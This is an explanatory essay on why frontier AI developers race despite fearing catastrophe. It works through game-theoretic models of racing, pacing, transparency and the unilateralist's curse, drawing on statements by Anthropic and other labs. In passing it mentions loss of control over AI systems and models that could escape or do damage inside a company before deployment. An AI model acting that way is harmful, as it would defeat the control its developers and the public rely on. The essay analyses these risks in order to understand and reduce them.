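# Strategic mistakes by frontier AI developers in competitive races

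## What counts as a strategic mistake in a race

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the current limit of capability. A handful of these companies are competing to build stronger systems. People inside and outside them call this a race, meaning a competition in which each party gains by being earlier than the others and so has a reason to be less careful in order to move faster. The heads of these companies say the technology could end in catastrophe, but they keep building it, usually giving competition as the reason. They may be reading a bad situation correctly, or they may be making a mistake, and the remedy depends on which is true.

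In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He named loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as dangers, and wrote that commercial competition can make them worse. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. Two months later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within ten days. Amodei had asked for pacing (holding the advance of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match), not a halt, so the releases contradict his request less than they seem to. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

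Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field at the end of 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists their newest flagships as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family, respectively. Michael Parekh's newsletter comparison *AI* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same capability score and puts their annualized revenue at about $70 billion and $81 billion, respectively. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI, compete with the three leaders. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from Meta and the leaders that year, seven of them from Meta. In China, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead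 of Chinese models.

### Why a company might race toward something it fears

A developer makes a strategic mistake when it chooses an option that serves its own aims worse than an available alternative, judged by what it could have known at the time. This definition excludes much bad behaviour. A company that keeps the profits and leaves the public to bear the danger may be acting wrongly without making a strategic mistake.

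Developers may race even if they all judge the prize, the danger and their rivals correctly, because they face a collective-action problem. Each chooses well for itself, given what the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had agreed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which the first to arrive takes most of the reward. Safety testing takes time, so the company that tests less gets ahead. This explanation is strong because the leaders are so close together that a company that stopped alone for six months could fall behind several others, who would then build much the same systems without it. Anthropic's conduct also fits. In September, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators, while slowing down depended on rivals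 and on a government waiver of antitrust law. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, so developers have some room to slow down alone. How much is hard to tell, since a company that can keep its position after a six-week delay may lose it after six months.

A reasonable error is a belief that was false but justified by the information available at the time. Developers can easily make such errors because rivals hide their progress, and nobody has a track record for estimating the chance that a system more capable than its makers will escape their control. Amodei's view that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 could be an example. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. If those months turn out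 to have mattered anyway, perhaps because laws and inspection schemes take years to build, his belief would have been false, though he had a decent argument for it. A critic could reply that people were already proposing a pause in 2023, so the counterargument was available to him.

That reply turns the same belief into an avoidable error, meaning a false belief that the information available at the time should have corrected, for instance one that survives through overconfidence or wishful thinking. *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) can be used to support this explanation. It argued that there was no real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, staff still moved between leading companies and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, so anyone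 could download them. If the paper is right, anyone who believed then that a rival was bound to race was overlooking public facts, and could make the belief come true by acting on it. These signs are now dated (every model in TecAdmin's November list is closed), so the argument applies more to what developers believed up to 2025 than to what they believe now. Money is a more lasting reason for suspicion, since people who stand to gain a great deal from a conclusion have reason to check it harder than usual. Martin notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Amodei himself, in an earlier essay covered by Quartz, called the trillions at stake a "trap".

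Some observers think all three explanations take talk of a race too much at face value, when it is partly a way to obtain money and light regulation. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a contest for market share and investors' cash, and observes that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market ahead of its share sale. Donald Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei, though, asks for binding rules, including a power to block training runs, which seems inconsistent with seeking light regulation. Sceptics answer with regulatory capture, the idea that an industry comes to control its own regulation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* traces this idea to the economist George Stigler. On this reading, heavy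 rules suit large companies because small ones cannot meet them. But since the sceptics' theory can explain lobbying both for and against rules, it needs to predict which companies will do which. If it is even partly right, some of what executives say about rivals does not express their beliefs, and so cannot be used to show that they were mistaken, though they may also believe claims that are profitable for them to make.

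### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The outcome of a decision doesn't prove whether the decision was good, because a sensible gamble can lose and a foolish one can win. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the quality of a decision can differ from the quality of its outcome. A developer can release a new model now or test it for six months first. Releasing now brings in 100 if all goes well. Waiting brings in 60, since competitors will take some customers in the meantime. A disaster costs 3,000 either way, and the tests would cut its probability from 5% to 0.1%.

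| Choice | Gain if all goes well | Chance of disaster | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 100 | 5% | −55 |
| Test first | 60 | 0.1% | about +57 |

Releasing now without testing first is clearly the worse choice, but 19 times out of 20 it will look like the better one, because the company that does it earns 100 while its cautious competitor earns 60. A company that tests first will still have the disaster once in a thousand times, but even then testing was the right decision.

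If the developer instead believes that the chance of disaster without tests is 0.5%, releasing now has an expected value of about +85 and is the right choice given that belief. Any mistake is in the 0.5% estimate. The error was avoidable if the company's own engineers had results pointing to 5% and nobody wanted to read them, but reasonable if nobody could have known better. Releasing now is the better choice as long as the risk of disaster is below about 1.4%. Beliefs about rivals can change that threshold. If the developer expects competitors to take nearly the whole market during the six months, so that waiting brings in 10 instead of 60, the threshold rises to about 3%. A developer that believes it has a fast rival will therefore accept about twice the risk, even if its arithmetic is correct.

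This makes the industry's record hard to interpret. Companies that moved fast have mostly made money and have not caused a catastrophe, but we would usually see the same record even if they had been taking a 5% chance of causing one.

### What a developer can be wrong about

Such a calculation depends mostly on beliefs about five things: the size of the prize, the rivals' position, the risk of disaster, the developer's own ability, and how rivals will react to the developer's actions.

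Demand for the best models is real. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and even if it is accurate, it measures demand rather than the extra reward for being first, which is what would justify racing. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump has said, and if that is true, almost any haste makes sense. Parekh's comparison is evidence against this so far, since two companies with equally capable models are each earning tens of billions of dollars a year and neither has shut the other out. That could change if AI systems start doing most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead might then grow by itself.

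Developers cannot easily see how far along their rivals are. A developer that overestimates a rival's progress gives up testing needlessly, and one that overestimates its own lead may plan on time it does not have.

People at Anthropic describe the risk of disaster very differently. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, while Infobae reports that a safety lead at the company put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The two statements are strictly compatible if the safety lead doubts that people will make the right choices. Even a high estimate would not determine what a company or government does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought it unacceptable to lag behind a rival, and someone who knowingly accepts that gamble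 has not misjudged the risk.

Amodei's "very small" depends heavily on his belief that a careful company can build these systems safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Anthropic has had security incidents of its own, which Amodei attributes partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. These incidents are weak evidence against him because the harm was small, but they do bear on the skill the strategy depends on.

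The rivals' reaction is probably the easiest of the five to forget, because it has not happened yet when the developer decides and has to be predicted. Anthropic's strategy is to lead so that others copy its safety practices, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because rivals copy the speed along with the practices. *Against racing to AGI* claims that, in general, an opponent is substantially less likely to race if one holds back, whereas Amodei expects authoritarian states to keep racing regardless.

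### Misperception and bargaining

Scholars of war have worked on the same question for decades, because leaders start wars even though wars leave nearly everyone worse off. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis used psychology to explain misperception, meaning leaders' false beliefs about each other's abilities, intentions and likely reactions. Leaders fit new information to what they already think. They see an adversary as more unified and deliberate than it is, and overestimate how far its actions are aimed at them. Jervis considered some of this reasonable, because nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory, and the same habit that misleads a leader in one crisis serves him well in many others.

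In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked whether fully rational leaders could still go to war. The puzzle is that war destroys things, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If each is certain it will win, both expect war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both sides that much.

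Fearon lists three possible reasons both sides could be so confident when their estimates conflict: emotional bias, the complexity of the matter, and private information. Only private information is consistent with full rationality, and it isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, because two rational sides would gain by sharing what they know. They fail to do so because each has a reason to bluff. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since German leaders expected some "blustering in St. Petersburg" whether or not Russia meant to fight. A developer that announces it is months ahead, or that it would slow down if others did, is hard to believe for the same reason, because the claim is useful to it whether true or false.

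Miscalculation, a wrong estimate of what one will gain or lose by acting, can therefore be a reasonable error. But Fearon also points out that rational leaders know the other side has information they lack, and so they trust their own estimates less. By that standard, a developer can be excused for not knowing how far along a rival is, but not for feeling sure about it.

Fearon's other mechanism doesn't require false beliefs. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't solve this commitment problem, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed. Powell (2006) later argued that disputes over an indivisible prize are also commitment problems. His argument carries over to the idea that only one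 company can win AI. The difficulty of dividing the winnings may be less of an obstacle than the lack of anyone who can hold the winner to a promise to share them.

### Three situations that look alike

The gunslingers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. They need someone to enforce an agreement not to race, because better information would not change either side's best choice.

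In a stag hunt, each side does best to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other races, so a false belief about the rival is enough to start a race that neither side wants. *Against racing to AGI* tentatively interprets the incentives in roughly this way. Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble resolving a pure stag hunt by talking. That would be harder for half a dozen companies, which may need an antitrust waiver before they can discuss the matter.

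People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. Martin says that the AI companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and explains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But such an assurance would be enough only in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

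A security dilemma arises when one side's effort to be safer makes the other less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Amodei's proposal to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China may be an example. He wants American companies to keep their lead so that they have time to be careful, but Chinese leaders may take the same measure as a reason to hurry. As Fearon remarked about arms spirals, if the first side did not foresee the reaction, its trouble came from miscalculation rather than from the lack of a world government.

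## Models in which well-informed developers still race

Economists and game theorists have studied how much racing they can explain without assuming that developers make mistakes. Their models have a few developers who know the size of the prize, the danger and one another's options, and who each do whatever serves them best. If these developers race, then racing by real companies doesn't show that those companies have misjudged anything.

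### How much risk makes restraint possible

In one model, two sides can each build a very powerful AI system or hold back. If neither builds, both get a payoff of zero. A side that builds alone gains W if its system is safe. With probability p, the disaster risk, the system is unsafe and both sides lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. A side that finishes second to a safe system loses W.

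If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, and holding back is worth zero. Building is therefore better only if (1 − p)W exceeds pD, which means that p has to be below a threshold:

p* = W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

If the other side builds, a side that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and gives up its chance of winning. So building is the better reply unless disaster is certain. The table shows one side's average result when W is 100 and D is 900, which puts p* at 10%.

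| What the two sides do | Disaster risk 5% | Disaster risk 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the other holds back | +50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| This side holds back, the other builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both end up at −45 when they could have had zero by both holding back. At 20% it is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Both games can arise without either side being mistaken about anything.

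People who favour racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose to the other side. The size of that loss does not affect p*, because nobody loses if nobody builds. But a larger loss makes it more dangerous to trust a rival who turns out to be building, so racing becomes harder to stop even in a stag hunt.

By this arithmetic, if the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%, as the Anthropic safety lead estimated, the race is a stag hunt so long as extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would probably agree that extinction is that bad. But W and D depend on who is deciding, and an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing in time for him may value winning much more than a government would.

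The result also depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. If the loser's system could cause a disaster too, holding back would lower the danger even if the rival kept building. If the risk were high enough, holding back could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

### When somebody is certain to build it

Having nobody build AGI may not be a realistic alternative. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates,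 both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but counts the added danger as a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating rival. The gain is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and a coordination game if it is above 20.

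Fear of coming second matters here, unlike in the p* calculation, because one country comes second even when both are careful. If second place were worth 90 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would shrink to 2.5, and a fairly modest danger would make restraint stable.

In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second to accelerate adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would like to relax. It looks doubtful, as does the me-too reasoning that "they are doing it anyway", since two hurried projects could well be more dangerous than one.

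They also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. The countries can then agree to stay careful and threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats. This works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that both countries earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both rush. As AGI gets closer, they have less future income to lose, so the threat deters them less. Two countries that had sensibly cooperated for years could therefore start racing when AGI is near, even if neither has changed its mind about the danger.

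Much of the public case for racing assumes that racing is best whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* calls this the "central tenet" of that case. In both of these models, the assumption holds for some parameter values and fails for others, so anyone who asserts it is making a claim about how large the danger is, perhaps without noticing.

### More companies and less safety

Real companies choose how much to spend on safety and have more than one rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the probability that AGI ends in disaster but delays its arrival.

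They find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. A simplified calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to its speed. With two equal firms, one that doubles its speed raises its chance from 50% to 67%. With ten, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, so the gain is about half as large. But a firm's spending on safety only matters if its own system arrives first, and the chance of that falls from 50% with two firms to 10% with ten. The benefit to the firm of spending on safety therefore falls by four fifths, compared with about half for speed, so the firm shifts money to speed.

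More surprisingly, firms race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, whereas the expected value is positive in smaller markets. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

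An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 400 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 30%. Winning the race is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. A firm that stays out while others race can expect −120, since it suffers the same disasters and never wins. If it joins as the tenth equal competitor, it can expect −113. Both expected values are negative, but joining is slightly better as long as one more competitor doesn't noticeably raise the risk. The 30% risk is above p*, which is 20% for these values, so the same numbers in the two-player game would give a stag hunt.

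In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources make the race safer because firms can put them into safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources make the race more dangerous. This makes it hard to infer a company's intentions from its budget.

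The model also offers an explanation, other than regulatory capture, for why executives warn about AI and ask for rules while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago article that a firm may want common rules simply because they relieve the pressure to cut safety. Such a firm could sincerely believe its warnings and still have good reason to keep building, though this doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

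### Racing and pacing

The models so far mostly give developers a choice between fast and careful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a steady rate g, which is above zero but below the firms' full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits, and the danger grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

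In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. Each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and ask which patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

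| Effective hazard | Equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing | Above 1 |

Firms that race advance faster than firms that pace by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the danger costs them, so they prefer racing together to pacing together. Racing is then neither a trap nor a mistake for them. The public may still be much worse off, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

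The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. Pacing costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard while the leader remains ahead. If the hazard is greater than that cost, the leader benefits from slowing down for a while, even without cooperation. Only a leader can avoid the hazard this way, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm.

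Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing straight away and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. Each firm correctly expects the other to race, but if each had expected the other to pace, those expectations would also have been correct. Such a race depends on what the firms expect, even though neither expectation is false, so it is hard to classify as simply a result of bad incentives or of error.

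Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. The outcome also depends on where the firms start. If safety is far behind, the leader races on even when the danger is high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed to danger in the meantime. If safety is closer behind, the leader stops and lets its rival draw level, and then both advance at the pace of safety. This is awkward for Amodei's proposal, which combines pacing with trying to preserve the American lead over China, although the model is about two firms and other arrangements may be possible.

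Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can't see each other's unreleased models. Suppose each firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the model. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains ground until its rival notices and starts to race. By then, its lead is (1 − g) times the lag, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. The rival can't catch up because neither firm can go faster than full speed. A longer lag makes this lead more valuable, so at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a certain limit.

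The longest tolerable lag can be very sensitive to the danger. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety level, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. That is roughly a sevenfold increase, though the units have no real-world meaning. When firms could see each other immediately, they could sustain pacing whenever they both preferred it to racing. The lag brings back something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms prefer restraint but can't sustain it.

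On this account, admitting outside evaluators, which Anthropic was willing to do alone, could have a practical effect as long as rivals learn what the evaluators see. The result assumes that an unreleased model is harmless. If a model can escape or do damage inside the company, the danger begins before deployment, and a firm that understands this has less reason to race in secret.

### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

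Greater danger encourages restraint in the p* game, the RAND model and Fudenberg and Koh's work. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers two players who are about to deploy AGI and asks when each would rather lead than follow. The leader pays a cost I and gets most of the value V if the system is safe. The follower gets a share S, which Tan assumes is close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both lose D.

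The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. If π is the probability that the system is safe, leading beats following if V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D, the loss from disaster. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

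Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each player 400. The follower gets none of the prize but still bears the cost of a disaster. A player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 112.5. With a prize of 50, deploying is worth −50 on average and following is worth −80. If the cost of a disaster doubles to 800, the upper threshold rises to 212.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so players knowingly deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

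Tan attributes the contrast with RAND to timing. Abraham and colleagues ask whether the players would start a race, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. His result depends mostly on that assumption. In the p* game too, the size of D makes no difference to a side whose rival is certain to build. It matters only if mutual restraint is still possible. Tan assumes that more research time makes the system safer, but he compares only leading with following, so he leaves out what the players could gain by both waiting. His result therefore describes the last stage of a race well if the race can no longer be stopped, but it is weaker evidence that stopping is impossible.

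He is also less optimistic about transparency. If monitoring proves that a rival is far from ready, the leader can go back to weighing costs and benefits as usual. But if it shows a lagging developer that its rival is about to deploy, that developer may rush out an unsafe system first. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a small lead brings only somewhat higher profits and never ends the game. Whether transparency calms a race near its end therefore seems to depend on whether a developer can win the race outright.

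### How much faster a race might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between customers and capability research. When all three race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%.

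Two forces push the three companies above the common pace. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is the commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. The second, the hazard externality, is that each company considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan measures the strength of these forces by how much the accumulated hazard must fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing company requires 8.3 points, 7.5 of them because of the contest.

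| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

How much of the gap between 75% and 6% the contest explains depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If one removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. When Gan starts instead from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. The safest conclusion is that the two forces multiply each other, since neither alone produces anything like the full race.

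Companies that correctly judge the value of a small lead could still race very hard for it, even in a contest that is far from winner-take-all. In Gan's calibration, a company with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. A three-month lead, closer to the gaps between the American companies today, would raise its chance only to about 38%.

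One company's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This only partly fits the claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a believable commitment to caution should lead competitors to slow down. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals may even speed up if the prize is modest compared with what each company keeps anyway.

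The exact figures deserve little trust. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as assumptions. The 6% probability under the common rule also depends on the companies nearly stopping capability research. If the rule can delay them by no more than 12 months, the probability is still 47%. The model also leaves out income from customers during the period, which is presumably a large part of what real companies compete for.

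### What a race without mistakes can prove

These models show that developers can end up in a race, even a very dangerous one, without making a mistake. The result is fairly robust because it holds for different players and different kinds of danger. AI companies therefore aren't necessarily deluded if they build something they fear.

These models mostly rule out error by assumption, so they can't show whether, or how often, real developers misjudge the risks, the profits or their rivals. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they give both countries complete information and the same view of the risks. Fudenberg and Koh give their firms correct knowledge of the danger and the profits, and leave doubts about a rival's rationality to a separate paper, *Racing to Ruin*.

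Most of the models also assume that a developer who holds back alone gains little safety. That may be true when several companies are equally advanced and none is watching the others for a signal. But the assumption depends on how rivals will react, and developers can believe it without having checked. If a rival would have slowed down in response, a company that raced because "they will build it anyway" made a mistake, even though it followed the models' logic.

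Even if a model fits the industry's behaviour well, that would not show that companies are well informed. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and then chooses how strongly the prize rewards early arrival so that this is their best choice. If the prize actually depended half as strongly on early arrival, well-informed companies would put about 8% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. Companies that overestimated the reward for being early by a factor of two would still put in 50%, and an outsider who saw only this allocation could not distinguish them from the rational racers in the model.

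## Models in which wrong or unequal beliefs drive the race

Two developers with the same goals may race solely because they disagree about the danger. In the game with the threshold p*, let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, so building alone is worthwhile if the disaster risk is below 10%. Developer A thinks the risk is 5%, and developer B thinks it is 20%. The table shows what each expects based on its own estimate.

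| What the two developers do | Worth to A | Worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +0.5 | −2.6 |
| Only B builds | −1.4 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

A's optimism is enough to start the race, even if all of B's beliefs are correct. B would restrain itself if A did, since building alone is worth −1 to it. But A expects to gain 0.5 by building alone, and once A builds, B does better to build as well (−1.8) than to wait (−2.6). Both therefore build, and even A expects −0.45, compared with 0 under mutual restraint.

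If the true risk is 20%, A's error causes the race. If it is 5%, B is wrong, but B's error does no harm here because two developers who both believed the risk was 5% would also race. The race becomes avoidable if A's estimate rises above 10%, even if A and B still disagree.

A could also hold back without changing its estimate of the danger. It gains 0.5 only if B doesn't respond. If B can see A start and has time to catch up, A's choice is between 0 for waiting and −0.45 for starting, so A should wait as long as B also waits. If A overlooks this, it has misjudged how B will react, even if it is right about the danger.

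Now suppose both developers are pessimists who put the risk at 20%, so they are in a stag hunt, but neither knows what the other thinks. Each does better to build if it believes the other is more than about 56% likely to build. If they instead put the risk at 11%, just above the threshold, a 10% chance that the other will build is enough. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible. In this game, building can be the better choice even when the other developer is far from certain to build, so the argument works only if the probability that the other will build is low.

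### The most optimistic developer decides

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases where any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the group, and has probably overestimated the value.

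Suppose the true disaster risk is 15% and building is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. Each developer's estimate is normally distributed around the true risk, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single developer will wrongly build if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers making independent estimates, the probability that at least one builds is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten it is 82%.

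Real developers probably don't form their estimates independently, since they read much of the same research and hire from one another. If the correlation between any two estimates is 0.5, the 58% chance that at least one of the five developers builds falls to about 41%. If the estimates are perfectly correlated, it falls to 16%, because five developers with the same estimate are no more likely to go wrong than one. A shared bias, however, raises the chance. If wishful thinking lowers every estimate by 5 points and the remaining errors are independent, each developer builds half the time, and at least one builds 97% of the time.

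The agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model are all unbiased and want what is best for everyone. The problem is close to the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the average judgment of a large group tends to be accurate. As a group grows, its highest estimate becomes less accurate even though its average improves.

Competition makes the curse worse. If the other four developers reason as B did, they will follow the first one to build, so the 58% becomes the chance that all five build. Competition also removes a useful warning. If the others abstained, an optimistic developer would have reason to wonder whether it had missed something. Instead it sees them building and may conclude that they agree the danger is small, even though some are building only because it did.

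Developers could pool their estimates. If the five in the example acted on their average, the chance of wrongly building would fall from 58% to about 1%, or to about 10% with a correlation of 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. They also describe a remedy that requires no communication. It is borrowed from auctions, where a sensible bidder bids less than its own estimate because winning suggests that the estimate was too high. By their calculation, four agents should act only if the step looks better than break-even by one standard deviation. In the example, that means building only at an estimated risk below 5%, which cuts the chance that one of four developers wrongly builds from 50% to 9%. (The calculation assumes that, before seeing any evidence, the developers thought the risk equally likely to lie above or below 10%.)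 Altruists would want to follow this rule, but rivals in a race have less reason to, since a developer that ignores it may be the only one to build.

The same reasoning applies to any agreement that a single member can spoil. If a pacing agreement needs all five developers, its success depends on the developer least worried about the danger.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support discouraging people from acting alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has some force as a defence of inventors and dissenters in general. It is weaker for a technology that might cause an irreversible disaster, because if many such disasters had happened, nobody would be left to study the history.

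### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

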